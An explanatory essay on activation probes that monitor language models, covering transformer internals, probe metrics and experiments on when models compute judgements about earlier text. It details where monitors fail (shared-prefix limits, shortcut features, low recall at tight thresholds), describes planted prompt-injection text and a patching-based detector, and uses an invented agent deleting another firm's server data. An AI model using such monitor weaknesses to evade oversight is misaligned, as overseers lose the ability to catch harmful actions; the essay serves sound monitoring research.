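# When to Probe a Transcript: Read-Time and Query-Time Computation in Activation Monitoring

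## How a model processes a transcript and what a monitor can read

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the internal states of a large language model while the model works. It raises an alarm when those states suggest a problem, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or an agent about to delete data it should leave alone. Developers already run such monitors on public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the research it describes informed the monitors that now protect Gemini, Google DeepMind's language model, against misuse for cyberattacks. What a monitor can detect depends on what the model has computed by the point where the monitor reads its states, so the order of the model's computation matters.

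### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transcript is everything in the model's context, in order. In a simple chat, it contains a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's messages and the model's replies. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, produces a longer and more varied transcript. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a monitor trained at Reflection AI on sessions containing user requests, the model's reasoning and responses, its tool calls, the results of those calls, and system messages. The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, with formatting markers between the parts.

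A token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. Tokens and words match more closely in English. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes up through a stack of layers that each add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result, which stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers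 and vectors of 16,384 numbers, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in an earlier draft of the textbook. A single token therefore produces about two million numbers, and a session of 10,000 tokens produces about twenty billion. A monitor reads only a small part of these, and someone has to choose which part.

### Attention and the cache

Most of the work in a layer concerns one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. At each position the layer computes three vectors from the activation: a key, a value, and an attention query (a technical term, to keep apart from a query in the ordinary sense of a question or an instruction). It compares the attention query q at position i with the key k at each position j, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the values v:

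weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √d)

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × v_j

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. A real layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

The condition j ≤ i matters for monitoring because it means each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Models are trained with this restriction because a model with access to the next word could copy it instead of learning to predict it.

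Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide". The text up to "it" doesn't settle which, and the textbook suggests that the activation there might hold aspects of both. That activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so it doesn't change when the model processes "wide". Only the activations at "wide" and later can reflect the answer. Similarly, when a monitor goes back to an old message that the conversation has since made important, the activations there still lack any information they lacked when the model first processed the message.

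Since the earlier vectors never change, the software that runs the model computes the keys and values for each position once per layer and stores them in the KV cache. The model processes each new token using only that token and the cache. The cache might contain a finished judgement about an earlier passage or only the information needed to form one, and the architecture doesn't determine which. Attention in each layer reads what earlier positions held on entering that layer, so if the model reaches a conclusion at layer 40 while processing an early passage, later tokens can read it only from layer 41 onwards.

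A model performs the same computation on a prompt and on its own reply, but the timing differs. All of a prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process thousands of positions at once, though each position can still draw only on itself and earlier ones. The model generates a reply one token at a time because it has to choose each token before it can process it. An agent session alternates between the two. A user message or tool result arrives in bulk, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, the tool runs, and its result becomes the next block of input. Each time the model begins to reply, the last token before the reply is called the end-of-prompt position, and it usually belongs to the formatting that opens the model's turn. The activation there can incorporate information from the whole prompt, and the model uses it to produce the first token of the reply.

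### The linear probe

A probe is a classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear:

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a token with h = (1.5, 0.4, −0.6), w · h is 3.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.3. Adding b gives 1.3, and the sigmoid of 1.3 is a score of 0.79. For a token with h = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), w · h + b is −1.3, and the score is 0.21. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the first token but not the second.

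To find the weights, the developer runs the language model over labelled texts, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. If the first token above came from a harmful text, its penalty would be 0.24; if it came from a harmless text, 1.54. The language model does not change. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic this way on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. The developer must also choose a layer and a rule for pooling the many tokens of a text into one score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B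 after trying the alternatives.

A linear probe does little more than add up evidence in the activation. If the model has determined, at the position being probed, that a request is dangerous, and this appears as a consistent direction in the activation, the probe can detect it. If the model has not determined this, the probe can only rely on features that happened to correlate with danger in the training data. McKenzie and colleagues found an example of this with a probe slightly more complex than a linear one. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency".

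### How good a probe is, and what it costs

AUROC and the false-positive rate recur in this literature. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful conversation scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches two of the three harmful conversations and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. At 0.8, it catches only one harmful conversation and flags no harmless ones.

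A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most of the conversations it is meant to catch when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on test data unlike their training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model given the same task caught 55%. If ten of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, that probe would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about four of the ten. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for judging such monitors and use a version that weights the region between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

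A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per session or per token. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, their monitor detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. A session has thousands of tokens and any one of them can trigger a flag, so the rate per token has to be far lower than 5%.

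Developers accept these limits mainly because probes need little extra computation. The usual alternative, a text monitor, is a second language model that has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already produced. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has, and it reduced the model's throughput by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it ran on an extra graphics processor. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than language models of comparable accuracy. Probes are also fast, because the score for a token is ready almost as soon as the token is. A probe can therefore flag a malicious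 request before an agent acts on it, which is the intended use in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026).

There is little evidence so far for the more ambitious case for probes, that activations contain something no later reading of the transcript could recover. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the internal states of the original run, and others used states from a rerun with different wording, different formatting or an added system prompt. Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, though it helped more in cases where rewording the input changed the model's behaviour. The reruns used the same model, so the result does not show that text alone would do as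 well. It does suggest that the best reason to read live activations is that the model has already computed them.

### The server example

In an invented session, a user has an agent tidy up a small firm's computer systems. In the third message the user mentions that the server belongs to another company, which lets the firm keep some files on it. The work moves on to invoices, backups and a broken script. Twenty messages later the user writes, "now clear the server".

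Neither message is alarming alone, because people often mention who owns what and administrators routinely clear servers. The danger that the agent will wipe another company's data comes from the two messages together. The model could represent this danger at any of five tokens.

| Position | What the model has processed by then | What a probe could find there |
|---|---|---|
| The early passage | Who owns the server, but no request | Ownership, or at most a general warning about the server |
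| The later request | Both facts, from the word "server" onwards | The danger, if the model connects the two at once |
| The end of the prompt | The whole prompt | The danger, if it affects the reply that is about to start |
| The reasoning | The prompt and the model's own notes so far | The danger, perhaps in plain words |
| The tool call | All of that and the command as it takes shape | The danger, just before the deletion |

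The backward-only rule settles part of the first row, since no activation in the third message can reflect a later request. The model could still mark the server as something to leave alone in case such a request comes, but the session contains hundreds of other facts that might matter later, and most never will. The second row is less certain than it looks. At "clear", the text has not yet specified what the user wants cleared. At "server", both the request and the server's ownership are available to the model, but its immediate task is to predict how the user's message continues, and ownership helps little with that. Connecting the two becomes more useful at the end of the prompt, where the model has to begin an answer.

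Existing probes read activations at different positions. For questions with a fixed set of answers, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reads the residual stream at the end of the prompt, while recent production monitors pool over many positions. Some, like the one from Alfano and colleagues, also carry a memory from token to token and might in principle connect the two messages themselves, if they were trained to. The model may also never connect the messages. It would then delete the data without any activation having represented the danger, so a probe trained to detect that danger would have no representation of it to read.

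When a model reads something that will matter later, does it work out why immediately, or does it store the facts and combine them only when something calls for it? In the first case, a probe on the third message could flag the problem twenty messages early. In the second, that probe would detect only an ordinary remark about who owns a server, no matter how much training data it had. Monitoring would have to wait until the request or later, or someone would have to ask the model about the remark sooner.

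## What read-time and query-time computation mean, and how to tell them apart

Read-time computation is work the model does at the tokens of a passage as it processes them, before any query. Query-time computation is work the model does at or after the query, using what it stored about the passage. A query here means whatever in the transcript first makes the earlier content relevant, such as a question, an instruction or a decision the model must make. In the server example, the passage is the third message, where the user mentions that the server belongs to another company, and the query is "now clear the server".

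The terms "read-time" and "query-time" describe when a model computes a specific result, such as the judgement that clearing this server would destroy somebody else's data. Any model does some work on the third message while reading it, at least enough to connect "server" with "another company". The model computed the judgement at read time if it first appears in the activations of the third message, and at query time if it first appears at the request or later. A message in between, such as one about backups, might already lead the model to work it out, in which case that message was the query. In lazy retrieval, the model stores the information needed for a judgement while reading and combines it only when a query arrives.

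### What the earlier text fixes

Write h(l, t) for the activation at position t after l layers, and h(0, t) for the vector with which the token enters the model. That vector depends only on the token and its position. Because attention looks only backwards, each layer computes

h(l, t) = F_l( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) )

If every activation on the right depends only on tokens 1 to t, so does the one on the left. The property holds at the bottom layer and carries over from each layer to the next, so it holds at every layer.

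Two transcripts that agree up to position t therefore have identical activations at every position up to t, in every layer. If two sessions are identical until the last message, where one user writes "now clear the server" and the other writes "now back up the server", a probe that reads only the shared part must give both the same score. Its AUROC over a set of such pairs is exactly 0.5, and a bigger probe, more training data or access to all layers would not change that. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely on the same fact in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* when they note that a model cannot do work specific to a question before the question appears. Such pairs are also a good test of any probe said to predict a misaligned action.

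The argument covers only transcripts with the same beginning. When beginnings differ, early activations can still predict what is likely to follow. Suppose that 1,000 sessions mention an outside owner and 100 of them end in a harmful deletion, while 10 of another 1,000 sessions without the mention end that way. A probe that detects only the mention separates harmful from harmless sessions with an AUROC of 0.72, counting ties as half. It could do this by learning the difference in base rates, even if the model had not judged whether any session was harmful. The probe would also flag 900 harmless sessions along with 100 harmful ones.

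How far ahead such predictions reach depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model's processing of the text so far reveals about later tokens. In a task built on a formal grammar, this information mainly concerned the next few tokens, while in path-finding tasks the amount of information stayed high much further ahead. A model's own replies are easier to predict than a user's messages, because the activations at the end of the prompt produce the probabilities for the reply's first token. Those activations can't contain the results of the random sampling that follows, or the contents of a tool result that hasn't arrived.

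### Four possibilities for the server

The model may compute its judgement while reading the third message and store it. The request has not arrived yet, so the judgement has to be conditional, such as that changing this server would harm a third party. When the request arrives, later tokens only need to retrieve that judgement.

Under lazy retrieval, the activations at the third message encode the fact of ownership but nothing about harm. A probe there could still learn to flag remarks about ownership, but it would then raise false alarms on harmless ones.

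Now suppose the user had opened the session with "today we are going to wipe the server, here is some background". The tokens of the third message can then attend to the plan, and the model can compute the whole judgement while reading that message. This counts as read-time computation because it happens at the passage, even though the earlier query prompted it. The distinction matters when a developer collects training data, because if most of the sessions state the task first, a probe can look good at early detection and then fail on sessions where the dangerous request comes last.

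Finally, the model may never form the judgement, even if each fact can be decoded in its own place. A monitor that combined the facts would be making a judgement that the model had not made.

### Position and depth

In this literature, "early" can refer to position in the text or to depth in the stack of layers. These vary independently, so the model can form a judgement in a low layer at the last token of a long prompt, or in a high layer at the third message. Only position determines which text the model could have taken into account, while depth determines how much processing an activation has had and which later computations can still use it.

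Tang and colleagues used short texts in which objects go in and out of boxes. They first looked for a record of the boxes that grows from token to token, then for one that grows from layer to layer at the last token, and found neither. If a probe succeeds at layer 20 and fails at layer 5, the developer therefore can't tell whether the computation happened at read time or query time without also comparing positions.

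### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Before this question came up for monitors, researchers studied a related one, which was whether training on next-token prediction leads a model to prepare for tokens further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why activations at one position are useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because later tokens will need it. With breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token happen to be the ones that help later, even though the model did not prepare for later tokens.

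Myopic training separates the two by changing how a model learns. In ordinary training, an error at position 50 also adjusts the computation at position 10, because position 50 attends to position 10. These adjustments reward pre-caching, and myopic training removes them. Position 50 can still use whatever position 10 computes, but position 10 is no longer trained to compute things that help position 50. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

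Wu and colleagues first used an artificial task that a small model can hardly do without preparation. Each position receives a random number x. With probability p, the model must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions; otherwise it outputs the current x. A two-layer model does well if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored values later. Depending on p, ordinary models had a normalised loss between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic models between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models prepared the sines even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten of the values are never needed. So a model can learn to do work that will probably never be used, at least when there is only one thing to prepare rather than the hundreds in the server session.

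On ordinary text the effect was much weaker. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on web passages cut to 64 tokens:

| Model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Another model was trained to work only on the next token while reading the ordinary model's stored states. It reached 3.26, so the ordinary model was sacrificing very little next-token performance to help with later tokens. But the gap between the ordinary and myopic models widened with size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger and read far more than 64 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much they prepare for later tokens.

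A later paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), found a much larger myopia gap (3.29 against 2.53) in tiny models trained on children's stories, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Probes for grammar worked about equally well in both kinds of model, which suggests that simple syntax does not need pre-caching.

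They added a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training rewards in one place tends to appear in others, whether or not it is useful there. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes recovered even the squares that didn't affect the next legal move, though less well than those that did. This may be the most important of the three mechanisms for monitoring. If a model needs to recognise a dangerous request when it begins a reply, the same weights may produce some trace of that recognition at the request itself, even if the model does nothing there to prepare for the reply.

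Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less to predicting the text up to five tokens ahead than features that mattered for the next token. This again supports breadcrumbs as the usual source of apparent foresight. Many of the features with an unusually strong effect on later tokens involved code or the formal structure of text, so an agent's sessions might involve more pre-caching than ordinary prose.

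### Probes and their controls

The simplest test is to train a probe on the passage's activations and check whether it can recover the judgement. A high score has several possible explanations, and control tasks rule out some of them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words with their parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is much weaker evidence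 about ELMo, because the network could have learned almost any labelling.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these controls are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection is stronger for monitors, where the main worry is that a probe relies on some other regularity in its training data. More recent controls test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position,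 and the real probes score 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC higher than the control on average. A developer could do the same with agent sessions, where position might also predict the label.

A probe can also rely on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These probes are usually built by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that read like normal use. Noël paired each of six test wordings with each of six normal-use wordings, keeping the task text identical. Across three pairs that differed only in the normal-use prompt, the correlation between probe score and model size on the same four models ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Directions with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the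 published scores.

None of these controls detects a probe that does the computation itself. Suppose the activation at the word "server" in the later request encodes two facts separately, with a = 1 if another company owns the server and c = 1 if the user wants it cleared. A linear probe with the score a + c − 1.5 is positive only when both are true, so it detects the danger perfectly even though the model has only represented the two facts at the same token, without combining them.

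*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) gives an example. The task was to say where each object is after every sentence of a story in which people carry things between rooms. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B was right 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% by tracking the people and the objects' holders from sentence to sentence and applying a built-in rule that an object goes where its holder goes. The same decoder reached 98.5% when given only the vectors with which the current sentence's tokens enter the model, before any layer has processed them, so it had done the tracking itself. A developer may be happy with such a monitor if it works, but its success is not evidence that the model tracks anything.

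One remedy is to test the probe on something it could not compute itself. In their artificial task, Wu and colleagues chose sin(10x) because it has almost no linear relation to x, so a linear probe that recovers it must be reading something the model computed. For judgements about danger, it is rarely this clear that the probe could not have computed the answer itself.

A failed probe is weak evidence too. The information may be at another layer or a neighbouring token, or in a form that a linear probe can't decode. The training data may also be too small or too unlike the test data. In the story task, the raw tokens contained enough information for a decoder with the right structure to work out where objects were, even though the probe scored only 42.0%. A failure is informative when the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds at a later position. Only the shared-prefix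 argument, which relies on the architecture alone, proves that the information is absent.

### Moving the query and blocking attention

A more direct test compares putting the query before the passage with putting it after. The passage's activations can depend on the query only when the query comes first. If a probe can decode a judgement from those activations only in that order, the model probably doesn't make the judgement by default. If the probe decodes it equally well in both orders, either the model makes the judgement unprompted or the probe is computing it. A fair comparison also needs a version that starts with an irrelevant instruction of the same length as the query, because moving the query to the front shifts the passage's position and the passage's tokens may copy words from the query.

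Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, combined this test with attention blocking. To block attention between two spans of text, they set the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax, so those weights become zero and the remaining weights still add up to one. One block hid the instruction only from the passage's tokens, and the other hid it from every token after the instruction. Only the second had much effect on the answers, as one would expect if the model uses an instruction mainly when it answers.

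Blocking shows whether the model needs a particular route, but it is less helpful for telling a stored judgement from stored ingredients, since both would travel from the third message to the request along the same route. A different arrangement can separate them. Suppose one message says that the firm's archive is on a machine named Ada, a later one says that Ada belongs to another company, and the user then asks the agent to delete the archive. A researcher could hide the archive message from the ownership message alone, leaving both visible to the request. If the agent becomes less cautious, the model had been joining the two facts while reading. If nothing changes, the model may have joined them at the request, but it might do that only when the block prevents it from joining them earlier. Information can also take indirect routes through the tokens in between, and blocking puts the model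 in a state that never occurred in training.

### Activation patching

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and then lets the model continue. If the output shifts towards the other run's output, the model uses information at that position and layer.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching on rhyming couplets. The model reads a first line ending in a word such as "fright", followed by a line break, and writes the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, which looks like a plan for the whole line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break in the "fright" run with one from a run whose first line ended in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines then rhymed with the new word. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the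 replacement did almost nothing at any layer. Those models drew on the rhyme word itself while writing the second line, and patching that word changed the rhyme. All three models had the information at the line break, but only Gemma used it there. Other models may do so too, since Ma and Rui point to earlier work by Anthropic that found signs of a similar plan at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

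The Gemma result also shows that the effect of patching depends on both position and layer. Up to about layer 30, patching the rhyme word redirected the second line. Above that layer, patching the line break did so instead. Patching the comma between them had almost no effect at any layer, so a researcher who chose a position one token too early would have missed the plan.

Ma and Rui also found that inserting a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence at the rhyme word did not produce the new rhyme, so the effect came from the specific word and not from general disruption. When they patched attention heads one at a time, no single head made a measurable difference, but patching five heads together redirected 46% of the lines. A patch with no effect may therefore mean only that the model holds the same information somewhere else. A successful patch shows that the model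 can respond to an inserted activation, but Ma and Rui leave open whether the model relies on it as much in normal use.

Decodable information can be enough for a monitor, since a probe at the line break would predict the rhyme in all three models. Relying on a probe is riskier when the model does not use the information the probe reads. In the training data, that information may be correlated with the information the model does use. If the correlation does not hold in an unusual session, the model's behaviour will follow the information it uses.

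Patching also allows a less disruptive version of the Ada test. The researcher runs a second session in which the archive is on a different machine, then copies the ownership message's activations from that session into the original. The words "Ada belongs to another company" are the same in both sessions, so the swap removes only what the model had inferred by connecting them with the archive. If the agent's caution about deleting the archive disappears, the model had formed that connection while reading and was relying on it. Lazy retrieval is the most likely explanation if the caution remains and a probe for the connection fails at the ownership message but succeeds at the end of the prompt.

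## Tracking changing facts: evidence that models wait for the question

The most direct evidence on lazy retrieval comes from short texts in which facts change and only the last sentence shows which fact matters. Tang and colleagues used texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text first says where each object is, then describes up to twelve operations that put in, remove or move objects. It stops partway through a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the contents. If the model had updated its record of every box after each operation, it could read off the answer. Under lazy retrieval, it would have to find the operations that concern Box 1 and combine them at the end.

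In one of their examples, three of the boxes change as follows. The other four hold one object each throughout.

| After reading | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

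The right answer for Box 1 is the peach, the watch and the apple. The sentence about the jar doesn't affect this answer, but it would matter if the text had ended by asking about Box 2.

### What the probes recovered

Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the". The global probes test whether that activation encodes the contents of all the boxes. Each of 100 possible objects has its own probe, which classifies it as in one of the seven boxes or "not present". The local probes test only whether each object is in the box named in the last sentence. In the example, the probes for the peach, the watch and the apple should output yes and the other 97 should output no. The mention probes test whether each object has been named in the text at all.

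Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given text, and a probe can get those right by always answering no, so the main results count only objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, a model that Meta trained for programming, the global probes scored below 0.3 in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the activation held some information about the whole text, but not in a form that showed which object was in which box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

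The figure for the local probes is less impressive than it looks. Only three of the nine objects in the example are in Box 1, so a probe that always answered no would score 0.67. Recall and precision are more informative. At the final "the", the local probes found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were really there (precision).

A model could also keep its record somewhere else. Every operation in these texts ends with a box number, and by then the model has read the whole operation and could store that box's new contents. In the example, probes at the "1" that ends the last operation should find the peach, the watch and the apple. Tang and colleagues trained probes at these positions too:

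| Model and position | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the last sentence | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but the probes in the first row were wrong about seven of every eight objects they placed in a box. Tang and colleagues also tried probing at the full stop after the last operation and at the other words of the last sentence, and "the" worked best.

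The test on the operations is limited because its probes read only the last layer. Later tokens can't use anything that first appears there, so a record for later use would have to be in a lower layer. Another experiment partly addresses this. Probes trained to recover the accumulated state of all the objects mentioned so far, including removals, did little better than chance at the box numbers. This makes a running record unlikely, though a record that linear probes can't decode remains possible.

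Liu's story task supports the same conclusion. A small neural network identified people's locations correctly only 50.9% of the time when it read the activation at the end of each sentence separately, compared with 98.7% when it could also carry its own record from one sentence to the next.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel at the last token, once it knows which box matters. If it instead worked through the changes in order, one layer after another, probes would find only the peach in Box 1 at a lower layer, the peach and the watch further up, and all three objects near the top. But probes trained for these earlier contents did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents.

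### How the models add an object

To find out what the models do store while reading, Tang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one attention head sends to particular later components. They traced four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B. For the watch in the example, the steps are:

1. At the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", the first group attends to the phrase and stores the watch's place in the order of objects.
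2. At the "1" in the last sentence, the second group attends to the earlier "1" and copies that place.
3. At "the", the third group collects the place and passes it on.
4. The fourth group uses it to attend to the word "watch" and makes that word more likely as the answer.

Only the first step happens at read time. It links the watch to a box number but doesn't combine it with the peach already there. The model processes the opening description in much the same way. It uses mostly different heads for the first two steps, but order information travels in the same directions of the residual stream. In effect, the model adds the watch to a list of objects and boxes, and retrieves everything listed under Box 1 only at the last sentence.

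The researchers checked that the third group passes on an object's position rather than its name. They took the activation at "the" from a second text, which had different objects in a different order, and put it into the first text. The model then often named the object in the first text at the position that the second text called for.

### The removal tag

Removal is harder to handle this way because the model has already stored the jar's link to Box 2 and can't change those activations. Something else has to stop it from naming the jar.

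Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for the removed object, as a possible next word, with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. A weaker version of this effect appeared even when the last sentence asked about a different box. The model seemed to suppress the object everywhere instead of removing it from one box. Tang and colleagues found similar effects in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested.

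They then looked for the source of the suppression. For every pair of an object and a box, a probe classified the object as never there, there, or removed. Within the removal phrase, the probe could decode this information at both the object and the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. To see which the model used, they erased the information from one position at a time by removing the directions that the probe reads. When they erased it at the object in an early layer, the model went back to naming the removed object and still named the others in the box. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even across many layers. The model therefore uses the information at the object but apparently not at the box number, even though it is decodable at both. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same result.

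The model writes the tag at the word "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", before it reads any question, so some of its work is read-time computation. At "jar" it hasn't yet read "from Box 2", so the tag can't depend on which box the sentence names. The tags also don't build up into a running record, since the probes for accumulated state failed. The model marks each operation where it occurs and works out the combined result later. How it retrieves the tag at that later point is still unclear. When the researchers patched the whole removal phrase to test whether it conveys an object's place in the order, the answer changed as predicted only about 15% of the time.

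A tag on the object alone should cause mistakes whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Text | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | A pill, among other things | 56% | 27% |
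| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The peach, among other things | 62% | 1% |

The first case is debatable, because a person might also think the instruction was meant to say Box 3. The second is a clear error. In these two cases, erasing the tag in the best layer brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the failures, which supports the explanation. The explanation has limits, because Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in the third case. The larger model can therefore name an object despite an old tag when a later sentence puts the object back.

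### Pointers in place of answers

The idea that models look things up late predates the box experiments. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) studied 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that each combine a context with a request. In one experiment, the researchers took the activation at the last token of a prompt that asked for the city in a story and patched it into a prompt with a different story and a different question. In Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, patching before layer 13 changed nothing, and patching after layer 27 carried over the first prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question from the second prompt's story, so the last token held the question but not yet the answer in these middle layers. Of 106 combinations of model and task, 98 kept at least 70% of the usual probability of a correct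 answer after such a patch.

They also used the same patch as a simple defence against prompt injection, in which planted text diverts a model from its task. Copying the request from one trusted prompt raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on prompts with planted text from 15.5% to 97.5%. They then used the patch as a detector, flagging a prompt if a patch to or from the trusted prompt changed the model's answer. The detector caught 94% of the prompts with planted text and flagged 6% of those without it. When the planted text pointed to the correct answer, the detector caught only 36%, so it depends heavily on the planted text changing the answer. The experiment covered only one kind of question.

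Nothing changes in these stories, so they don't show when a model works out the effect of new information. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper describes a mechanism it calls a lookback. While reading, the model stores an address next to information that may be useful later, called the payload. When the question arrives, the model forms a pointer that matches the address, and attention uses the match to fetch the payload. The paper's explanation is that a model can't prepare for every possible question about a story, so it helps to store information in a form that is easy to find.

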